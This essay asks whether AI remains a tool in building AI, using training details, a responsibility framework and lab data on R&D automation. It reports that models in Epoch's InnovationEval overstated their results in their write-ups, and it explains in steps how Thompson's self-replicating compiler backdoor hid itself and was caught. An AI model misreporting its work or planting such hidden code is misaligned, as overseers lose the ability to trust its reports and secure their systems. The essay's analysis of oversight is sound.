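# Whether AI is still a mere tool in the building of AI, and who answers for the result

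## What calling AI a tool says about responsibility

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce text, code and other output on request. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, and they increasingly use existing models to do it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase.

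AI companies, courts and lawmakers often call AI a tool. The word implies that the people who make and use AI answer for whatever it does, since nobody blames a hammer. This view, the tool framing, raises a factual question about whether "tool" describes the part AI now plays in building AI, and a separate policy question about whether people should answer for AI as they do for their tools.

### How developers build a language model

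Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote line by line. Language models instead learn to perform tasks from data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Programmers write the code that runs the training, and the training sets the model's weights, the numbers that control how strongly the units of its network affect one another. These weights determine what the model produces.

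Most companies keep the details of this work to themselves, but the Allen Institute for AI released the code, data and intermediate versions of a model with 32 billion weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This makes the model a good example to study.

The team first needed programs to clean text, run the training on up to 1,024 specialised chips (GPUs) at once, and score the results. It then gathered web pages, academic papers and code repositories and removed duplicates, which left about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose a mix of roughly 6 trillion of these.

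In pre-training, the longest run, the model works through the text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the model makes a mistake. Olmo 3 went through 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. Shorter runs followed, first on selected mathematics and code and then on long documents. After some 47 days the team had a base model with broad knowledge but little polish.

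Post-training, which tunes a model to behave in chosen ways, took about nine more days. The team trained the model on example answers with worked reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good output, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Theory gives little guidance here, so the team ran these stages several times with different settings and kept what worked best.

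The Olmo team ran evaluations throughout. It tested data choices on small, cheap models and settled the recipe using models of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying it to the large one. At release, the last step, a developer can let the public download the weights or sell access to a model that stays on its own machines. The Olmo team published every stage. The 56 days of training and testing would have cost about $2.75 million at market prices for chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions.

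People made many choices along the way, down to sorting some of the benchmark tests by hand when a statistical method had grouped them awkwardly. But no one picked the individual weights or wrote down in advance how the model would answer a given question. That was already true of language models before AI systems helped build them.

The systems that now help are mostly AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines these as systems that "autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals", and lists four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. In practice a developer surrounds a language model with software that lets it run programs and use other applications over many steps, without a person approving each one. Agents also blur the stages just described, which assume fairly clear boundaries between developing a system,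 testing it and putting it to use. A company can deploy a model internally while its successor is still in the making, and set it to work on that successor. (In law, "agent" means something else: a person whom another has authorised to act on their behalf.)

### "Tool" as a description and as a rule

Philosophers call the tool framing the instrumental theory of technology. Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, traces it to Martin Heidegger's remark that people ordinarily see technology as a means to an end and a human activity. On this view, a computer differs from a corkscrew only in complexity. Neither has goals of its own, and a designer, manufacturer or user is responsible for any harm it causes.

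Some defenders of the theory describe what machines do. Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Gunkel cites later writers who hold that computers and robots will never do anything they aren't programmed to do. Other defenders care more about the consequences of describing machines as more than tools. Gunkel quotes Helen Nissenbaum on "the computer as scapegoat", as when a bank clerk blames the computer for an error, the customer accepts the explanation, and no one answers for the loss. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr makes the same complaint about present AI systems, arguing that the more the public humanises them, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility.

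Lovelace's description fits language models badly, since nobody specified most of what they do in any detail. This doesn't weaken Nissenbaum's worry, or Deborah Johnson's argument, which Gunkel also reports, that computers will remain products of human decisions and institutions however independently they come to behave.

Public debate tends to mix claims about what AI is with claims about how it should be governed. The writer Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that machines lack the forethought, intention and self-reflection that agency requires, and that AI should remain firmly under human control. The call for human control is a demand rather than a description, and nobody needs to make it about an ordinary tool such as a hammer.

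Employment law shows that one party can be responsible for another's actions even when the other is plainly not a tool. If a shop clerk carelessly injures a customer in the course of the job, the customer can hold the shop owner liable, even though the owner did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Agency on Respondeat Superior* requires that the clerk was negligent, was an employee, and was acting within the scope of the employment. The US Supreme Court treated the principle as well established in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). It applies even to acts the employer expressly forbade, according to a course text from Lumen Learning.

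The analogy is limited because the customer must first prove that the clerk was negligent, and it is unclear what negligence would mean for a program. The clerk is also a person who can be at fault, so responsibility does not rest wholly with the owner. Employment law therefore leaves open how to treat AI, but it does show that the person in charge of something can be responsible for what it does even if it is not a tool.

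Köhler (2020) argues similarly about moral responsibility in *Instrumental Robots*. On the account he adopts, a system is an agent if it represents its surroundings, has a goal, and can act when the surroundings fall short of that goal. A program that plays the board game Go probably qualifies. So does a police dog, yet the police routinely use dogs as instruments. The trainer has to prepare the dog properly and warn its handler of the risks, the handler has to keep it off bystanders, and each is responsible for lapses. If a dog and a machine both carry a five percent chance of hurting a bystander, Köhler sees no moral difference between using them. He also holds that unpredictability is no excuse, because anyone who sends out an armed robot knowing that its behaviour is impossible to predict is reckless.

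If Köhler is right, a thing can be an agent and an instrument at once, so Harari and Margaryan are arguing over a false choice. But his argument assumes that someone supervises the system and can stop it. Whether this is true inside an AI company is a question of fact, and answering it requires a more precise account of what using something as a tool involves.

### Three tests

Philosophers usually name two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an action: adequate control over it and adequate knowledge of what they were doing. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. But if he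 made that mistake because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance does not excuse him. They disagree about whether he must have had in mind a broken arm or just the chance that somebody would get hurt. The usual standard is "reasonable foreseeability".

Now put an instrument between the person and the outcome. The person has control at the start, in deciding what the instrument is for, and again at the end, in deciding whether to accept what it has produced. While it runs, the person relies on knowing how it behaves. This gives three tests of whether someone is using a thing as a tool:

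- **Purpose:** a person sets the goal.
- **Foresight:** that person can foresee roughly what the thing will do.
- **Review:** that person can check the result and refuse it.

Review affects what a person knows as well as what they control. Someone who could have checked but didn't is in the same position as John, who left the booklet unread. The test is therefore whether a person *can* check, regardless of whether they do.

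The three tests were devised for this reference and are not an established standard in philosophy or law. They measure only whether the word "tool" fits. A thing can fail all three while its owner remains liable for what it does, as the shop owner is liable for what the clerk does.

A hammer is clearly a tool because the carpenter decides to drive a nail, knows what the blow will do, and can pull the nail out if it bends.

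### The compiler that builds the next compiler

A compiler is a more instructive case, because programmers have for decades used compilers to build new versions of those compilers. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into binary code, which a processor can execute. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C itself, so they have to run the source code of each new version through the old compiler.

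Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), to show what can travel down that chain. He started with a harmless example. In C, a backslash and a letter together stand for a character that does not print, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose programmers want to add `\v` for a vertical tab. If they use `\v` in the compiler's own source to define it, the old compiler rejects the code because it does not recognize the symbol. So they first write that `\v` means character number 11, compile that version, and install the result as the official compiler. They then change the source back to the version with `\v` in it. That version now compiles, and each compiler binary passes the number 11 to the next, even though the number no longer appears in that part of the source. Thompson called this as close to a "learning"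 program as he had seen.

His attack relied on the same effect. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed. So he added a second alteration, which detected the compiler's own source code and put both alterations into the output. He could then compile this version once, install the binary and delete both alterations from the source. Whenever the doctored binary compiled the now-clean source, it produced another doctored binary, and the login program stayed open to Thompson "with no trace in source anywhere".

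According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes by thaliaarchi, Thompson has since confirmed that he did this inside his organisation. It came to light because a mistake in the hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The people who noticed rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, and unintentionally stopped the hidden code from being passed on. A note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture credits a later doctoral dissertation with a deliberate defence. Programmers compile the clean source with a second compiler of separate origin, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the output with the suspect binary. Under the right conditions, a mismatch reveals the hidden code.

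Whether the compiler passes the three tests depends on who is using it. It passes all three for Thompson, who set the purpose, knew what the program would do, and could have removed the trick at any time. For a colleague who installed it in good faith, it fails on foresight. It also fails on review if review means reading source code, though a check of the binary can still find the trick.

Nobody would blame the compiler for a break-in. Thompson would be responsible, because the compiler carried out his choice, possibly several generations after he made it. His own moral was also about people. He warned that nobody can safely rely on a program unless they wrote all of it, and that software from firms with people like him on the staff deserves particular suspicion. The case would be harder if no one had planted the flaw, but it still shows that machines helping to build machines is not enough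 to defeat the tool framing. A compiler can produce generations of successors while people still decide what each one is for and how it should work. The framing becomes harder to defend when machines start to make those decisions.

### Which choices pass to the machine

People often hand decisions to others. Open Casebook contrasts the shop clerk with an electrician who comes in to fix the lighting. The shop owner sets the purpose and can foresee the result in outline, but the electrician sets the hours and the fee, brings the tools, and chooses the method. The owner may check the work only by flicking the switch, unless the owner pays someone else to inspect the wiring. Because the electrician has this control, the owner generally need not answer for his negligence, but must answer for the clerk's.

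A coding agent, an AI agent that writes, runs and corrects software, is in some ways more like an electrician than a compiler. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing the work, and reports that they supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". But a customer injured by an electrician's work can sue the electrician, whereas if responsibility left the engineer along with the choice of method, no one would take it on. This is the worry behind what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

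Whether an AI agent is a tool depends largely on the task it is given. Anthropic distinguishes the tasks it gives its staff by how open-ended they are, and judges Claude's progress on the same scale. "The export button isn't working" is among the least open-ended. An agent given that task meets all three tests for being a tool, because the engineer has set the goal, can guess what a repair will look like, and can check it by pressing the button.

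An agent asked to find out why a network slows down under heavy load must decide where to look and which explanation to accept. The engineer still sets the purpose but can foresee less of what the agent will do, and checking the answer properly may take nearly as much work as finding it.

An agent that decided what the team should build next quarter would be setting the purpose of the work, and "tool" would no longer describe its role, even if a manager signed the plan. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. But the same agent can be assigned to fix a button and to plan the quarter in a single afternoon, and it is a tool only in the first job. Whether the word fits depends on the particular job and on what the people around the agent still decide.

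## AI that writes the code

A software company keeps its code in a shared store called the codebase. To change part of it, a programmer edits a copy and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read, question or reject. If they accept it, someone merges the edits into the codebase and the company starts running the new version. AI companies work this way too, including on the programs that train their models.

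### From request to merge

In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the cluster of linked machines running the jobs. Claude worked through the jobs, changing one setting at a time, and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, an option that programmers switch on to find faults. It reproduced the crash, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

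The engineer decided that the crashes had to stop. Claude made most of the decisions after that, such as which jobs to examine, which settings to try, and when it had enough evidence to name a cause. A few years earlier, the engineer would have made those choices too. In 2023, Anthropic's staff used chatbots to write short snippets, which they copied into their own files. By 2025, agents were editing whole files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents.

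Agents also do much of the testing. An agent typically runs the project's tests on its own change, reads any error messages and tries again before anyone looks at the result. A test is a small program that compares what the code does with what it should do. A person who writes the tests decides in advance what counts as working. If the agent wrote them along with the code, a pass means less, because the same misunderstanding can produce both a wrong program and a test that accepts it.

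A second copy of Claude then reviews each proposed change at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws. People review code too, but they struggle to keep up with the volume. Whoever approves the merge makes the final decision. Rejecting a change before the merge wastes only the work that went into it. A programmer can still remove a faulty line after the merge, but if the line was in the training code, it may already have spoiled a model's training, and removing it does not repair the model's weights.

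### What the percentages count

Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic's method misses some of the lines Claude wrote and the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. People therefore typed well under a fifth of the new code. One employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months.

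Google's best-known figure is similar but measures something different. AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. The figure excludes the large amount of older code that Google's products still run on. Google did not say whether it measured lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes, so the two percentages don't show which company relies on AI more.

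Neither percentage measures how much AI does alone. With autocomplete, a programmer starts a line, a model suggests the rest, and the programmer accepts it with a keypress. An interactive agent edits files while the programmer watches and corrects it. An autonomous agent completes a task by itself and submits a pull request. All three produce code "written by AI", so a company whose programmers relied on autocomplete could report a share of 75% without an agent ever having finished a task by itself. Google had already reached 25% four months before Claude Code came out.

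Three economists from MIT and the Wharton School compared these ways of working among 100,000 developers who used AI coding tools between 2022 and 2026, according to *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Autocomplete raised output on individual tasks by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to about 180%. Most of the gain came from tools that keep a programmer involved throughout.

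A better measure of what AI does alone would count the tasks that an agent completes without help. Anthropic has a measure close to this, which counts a Claude Code session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A person had still chosen the task in the successful sessions. Another copy of Claude judges success, which is a reason for some caution, and Anthropic notes that shifts in the mix of work can move the rate in the short term.

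Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), its October risk assessment of a new model, made a similar distinction. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning research and development as a whole, and said that some components were becoming automated but "humans remain involved". So a company can automate a lot of the code-writing without speeding up the whole process much.

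Some weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to a faster launch schedule. The term usually means AI systems that design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Here it referred to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is a much weaker claim. That claim fits Google's finding that people remain involved, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding on speed.

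Better data would help settle such questions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their work in practice. They propose metrics to track the extent of automation and its effects, including whether oversight can keep pace.

### Speeding up the training code

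AI systems have also improved the code that trains their successors. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google used it to speed up a kernel, a small routine that chips run repeatedly, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a run as long as Olmo 3's 47 days, that would save about 11 hours.

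Anthropic tests the same skill in each model it releases. Staff give Claude the training program for a small model and ask for the fastest version it can write. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The final version must pass the same correctness checks as the original, because the easiest way to speed up the program would otherwise be to leave out some of the training.

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

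Different starting points help explain the gap between Anthropic's 52-fold result and AlphaEvolve's 1%. Google's engineers had strong reasons to optimise Gemini's training code before AlphaEvolve worked on it, whereas Anthropic's test starts from code with a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns against reading its result as a speed-up of real training, and says that comparing models with each other, or a model with a person, is more informative. The fourfold human figure reflects what a skilled person can do in a working day, and a person with a month might do far better.

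In both cases, an AI system still found improvements that people had not specified, but people had chosen what to improve and how to measure it. Anthropic's staff set the goal and the checks before Claude started, and AlphaEvolve could make progress only because its evaluator could score each attempt. Few decisions in building a model have such a clear score.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, the company gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The difference is small, because output per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and started to climb only in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it.

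Lines of code are a crude measure of work. A model may take twenty lines to do what a careful programmer would do in ten. People also ask a model for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Anthropic's staff now use Claude to build exploratory tools and do cleanup they had put off for years. This code may well be useful, but it is probably worth less per line than the code they would have written anyway.

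Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

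There is a deeper objection, which would hold even if every new line were as useful as the old ones. Researchers also have to think of experiments, interpret the results and talk to one another, and faster coding does not speed up any of this. Suppose that they used to spend half their time coding. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

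where the exponents are the shares of time that each kind of work used to take. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. If padding means that the new code does only four times as much as before, output doubles. If coding used to take up 30% of researchers' time instead of half, eight times the code raises output about 1.9 times.

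This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. A stricter assumption is that each experiment needs fixed amounts of both. In that case, if coding took no time, researchers could spend twice as long on everything else, so they could run at most twice as many experiments and use at most twice as much code. If researchers really are producing eight times as much code, either code can replace some of the other work or much of the new code adds little.

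Progress also depends on chips, because experiments need computing power to run. If labour and computing power matter equally and a company has no more chips than before, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's judgment, in its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

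Data from ordinary software development suggest that work other than writing code is a serious constraint. In the study of 100,000 developers, those with interactive agents produced 741% more lines of code, or about 8.4 times as many, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Yet they opened only 65% more pull requests and published only 20% more releases, as Huxiu reports. The economists also estimated how easily AI's output could replace the human work that comes after it, such as review, integration and distribution. Their estimate was 0.25, on a scale where zero means that the two are needed in fixed proportions and one corresponds to the Cobb-Douglas formula.

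They also found that the supply of new apps in app stores has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes another study, of more than 700 software firms, which likewise found that agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of software that firms shipped.

An AI lab may benefit more than these firms do. Much research code serves a single experiment and never has to reach a customer, so a count of releases would miss some of the gain. Lab staff also know the models unusually well. But Anthropic has run into the same constraint. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

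### How far the coding agent is still a tool

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It says that some observers take the growing role of AI in research as evidence that full automation is on its way, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". The second view seems right for autocomplete. The programmer knows what the line is for, expects something like the suggestion that appears, and can reject it with a keystroke.

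People still set the purpose when they use agents. An engineer asked Claude to stop the crashes, and Anthropic's staff wrote the speed test. Agents that hand work to other agents choose smaller goals, but those goals serve a purpose that a person set, just as a builder who hires a plumber is still building the bathroom the customer ordered.

Foresight is weaker, and it depends on more than the wording of the task. In the speed test, staff could not predict which changes Claude would make, but they knew the result would be a training program that passed their checks. Little was lost if an attempt failed. The engineer with the crashing jobs knew less, because nobody had identified the cause and so nobody could say which settings Claude would need to change. Claude was also working on live systems. An engineer's foresight in such a case depends partly on what the agent has permission to change,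 and limiting that access is one way to keep its behaviour roughly predictable even when its method isn't.

Review becomes harder as the work grows. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The drop in errors is easy to confirm, but it doesn't rule out new faults elsewhere, and finding those means reading the fixes or testing the code around them. A person could do that in far less than four years, so people can still review this work.

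But passing the test depends on the reviewer understanding the code, and engineers used to gain that understanding largely by writing the code themselves. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that position can still refuse a change but may not know which ones to refuse.

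## AI that carries out the research

Writing code is only one part of AI research. The research group Epoch AI divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Claude was helping with the running phase when it traced crashes in Anthropic's training jobs to a debugging flag. An engineer had already decided that Claude should work on the crashes.

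The view of AI as a tool depends most on people doing the deciding and analysing, because that is how they set a project's purpose and judge its results. Agents could do all the building and running and still leave the deciding and analysing to people.

### Six levels of automation

Anthropic grades its research and development work by how much of it people still do. The scale starts at AL0, where no AI takes part. At AL1 and AL2, AI helps with work that people mostly do themselves. At AL3 people and AI collaborate, at AL4 Claude leads, and at AL5 Claude works without human involvement.

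Anthropic illustrates the upper levels with a broken data pipeline, a chain of programs that processes new data every night. At AL3, an engineer and Claude would diagnose the fault together. At AL4, Claude would run the investigation and write the fix, and the engineer might do little more than answer a question and approve the result. At AL5, Claude would handle the failure alone, and the engineer might learn of it only from a log.

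In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so roughly two thirds of all the work was shared between people and Claude. None of the work had reached AL5.

Claude produced most of these ratings, and it can miss what people contributed outside the record. Two researchers may settle on an approach over lunch, for example, and the record will show only Claude carrying it out, which would push the ratings up. A steady bias would affect February and September alike, so the rise between them is easier to trust than the level, provided the rater did not change much in between.

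The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation of this rise in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's data to forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The first prediction continues an existing trend, but the second requires work to start reaching AL5. The data so far show no work at that level, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

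A high automation level also doesn't settle whether Claude is a tool, because the scale measures how much people take part in the work, not who decided that the work was worth doing. A thermostat runs all winter without human help, but somebody chose the temperature. Similarly, if Claude repaired the pipeline alone overnight, it would be serving a purpose that an engineer had set long before, and the engineer could still inspect the repair in the morning.

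### Agent hours and the research intern

OpenAI uses a simpler measure, the time its agents spend running. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher by agent use had gone from modest use at the start of the year to more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

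An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. This total includes agents working in parallel and the subagents that other agents start. Four agents that each run for two hours make one agent-workday, whether they find a bug or only run commands that fail. Agent-hours therefore measure how heavily researchers use the technology, but are a poor measure of what they get from it.

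OpenAI's bolder claim was that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern passes the purpose test under this definition, because a person directs it and somebody has defined the task.

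OpenAI's own data suggest that people often direct the agents quite actively. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks where it could establish the outcome, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An assistant that needs correcting once or twice a day can still save a great deal of time, though whoever corrects it deserves part of the credit for its success.

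Other evidence of a change in daily work is more anecdotal. Fewer OpenAI researchers now take their problems with internal systems to office hours held by other teams, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main support channels have also declined. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

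OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch's six phases. Every kind of work grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That small fraction is weak evidence that people still make the decisions, because OpenAI was counting tokens. A program may take thousands of tokens and a decision to drop a project may take ten, so planning would look small by this measure whoever did it. OpenAI's direct statement is more useful. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

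Chan and colleagues propose metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that would fill some of these gaps. One is how researchers divide their time. A survey of their hours could show that they now spend their afternoons reading agents' reports instead of designing experiments, which a count of agent-workdays would not reveal. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing labour or that chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues would also track incidents in which AI systems subvert the people supervising them. They want companies and outside organisations to collect such figures, and OpenAI says that the law should require companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

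### What agents achieve with little help

To test what an agent can do on its own, which these workplace figures don't measure, researchers give it a problem and see how far it gets.

Agents are good at reproducing other people's research. In CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, the evaluator, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this measurement problem had grown by November 2026.

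Finding something new is harder, and the results are mixed. Anthropic's most striking success came from an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, a standard problem in AI safety. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, making mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally the strong model learns what the weak one was trying to convey without copying its errors. Researchers measure success as the share of the gap between the two models that the training recovers:

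gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's full score − weak teacher's score)

The full score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60 and the full score is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic gave this problem to a group of Claude agents and compared their results with those of two of its researchers. The researchers recovered 23% of the gap and the agents 97%. In the example above, the researchers' student would score 64.6 and the agents' student 79.4. Anthropic described the work in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which the newsletter Fred Talks (2026) reprinted in April.

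People chose the problem and the scoring, though, and the scoring helped the agents a lot. An agent with a score to raise can try an idea, check whether the score went up, and try again until the computing budget runs out. AlphaEvolve improved Google's code in the same way. A method selected over many such rounds may also get part of its score from quirks of the particular test.

Another study by Anthropic looked at a decision with no such score, what to do next in the middle of a project. The company compared the step a model proposed with the one the researcher had taken, and the model's was better in 64% of 129 cases. If the cases were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic chose the cases, and the model might do worse at other points in a project. Even experts disagree about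 which research step would have been wiser, so the result may also depend on who judged.

Epoch AI set a harder test, InnovationEval, and described the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and the models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so they weren't really inventing it.

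Agents recovered 97% of a gap in one experiment and only 15% of a gain in the other because the two were measured against very different standards. Anthropic compared its agents with two people working on an assigned problem. Epoch compared its models with a method already known to work. For every such method, researchers have tried many others that failed, and nobody builds a test around the failures. Most human researchers would probably score badly on InnovationEval too. Epoch's result therefore doesn't show that agents are worse than a typical researcher, but it does suggest that in autumn 2026 a lab could not expect its next important idea to come from a model working alone with a budget.

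In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents without a score. They gave the agents two research questions from human teams' unpublished work, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering. Those teams then judged the finished projects and rejected both.

Two projects are a small sample, and a researcher may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, this is closer to how research normally works, because no number measures whether an argument is convincing or a result matters. The agents could handle every technical step, but they did not produce work that the people best placed to judge it would accept.

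### An outside look at Anthropic's pace

Even if agents struggle with open-ended research, they could speed it up by doing everything else. The most thorough attempt to measure this speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Some of the data covered unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

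METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

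Other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

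METR then guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", hints that such contributions might come soon. Both findings fit Anthropic's own ratings, in which Claude leads a quarter of the work and does none of it entirely alone. AI can double the speed of research while people remain involved in every project.

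Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted material. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

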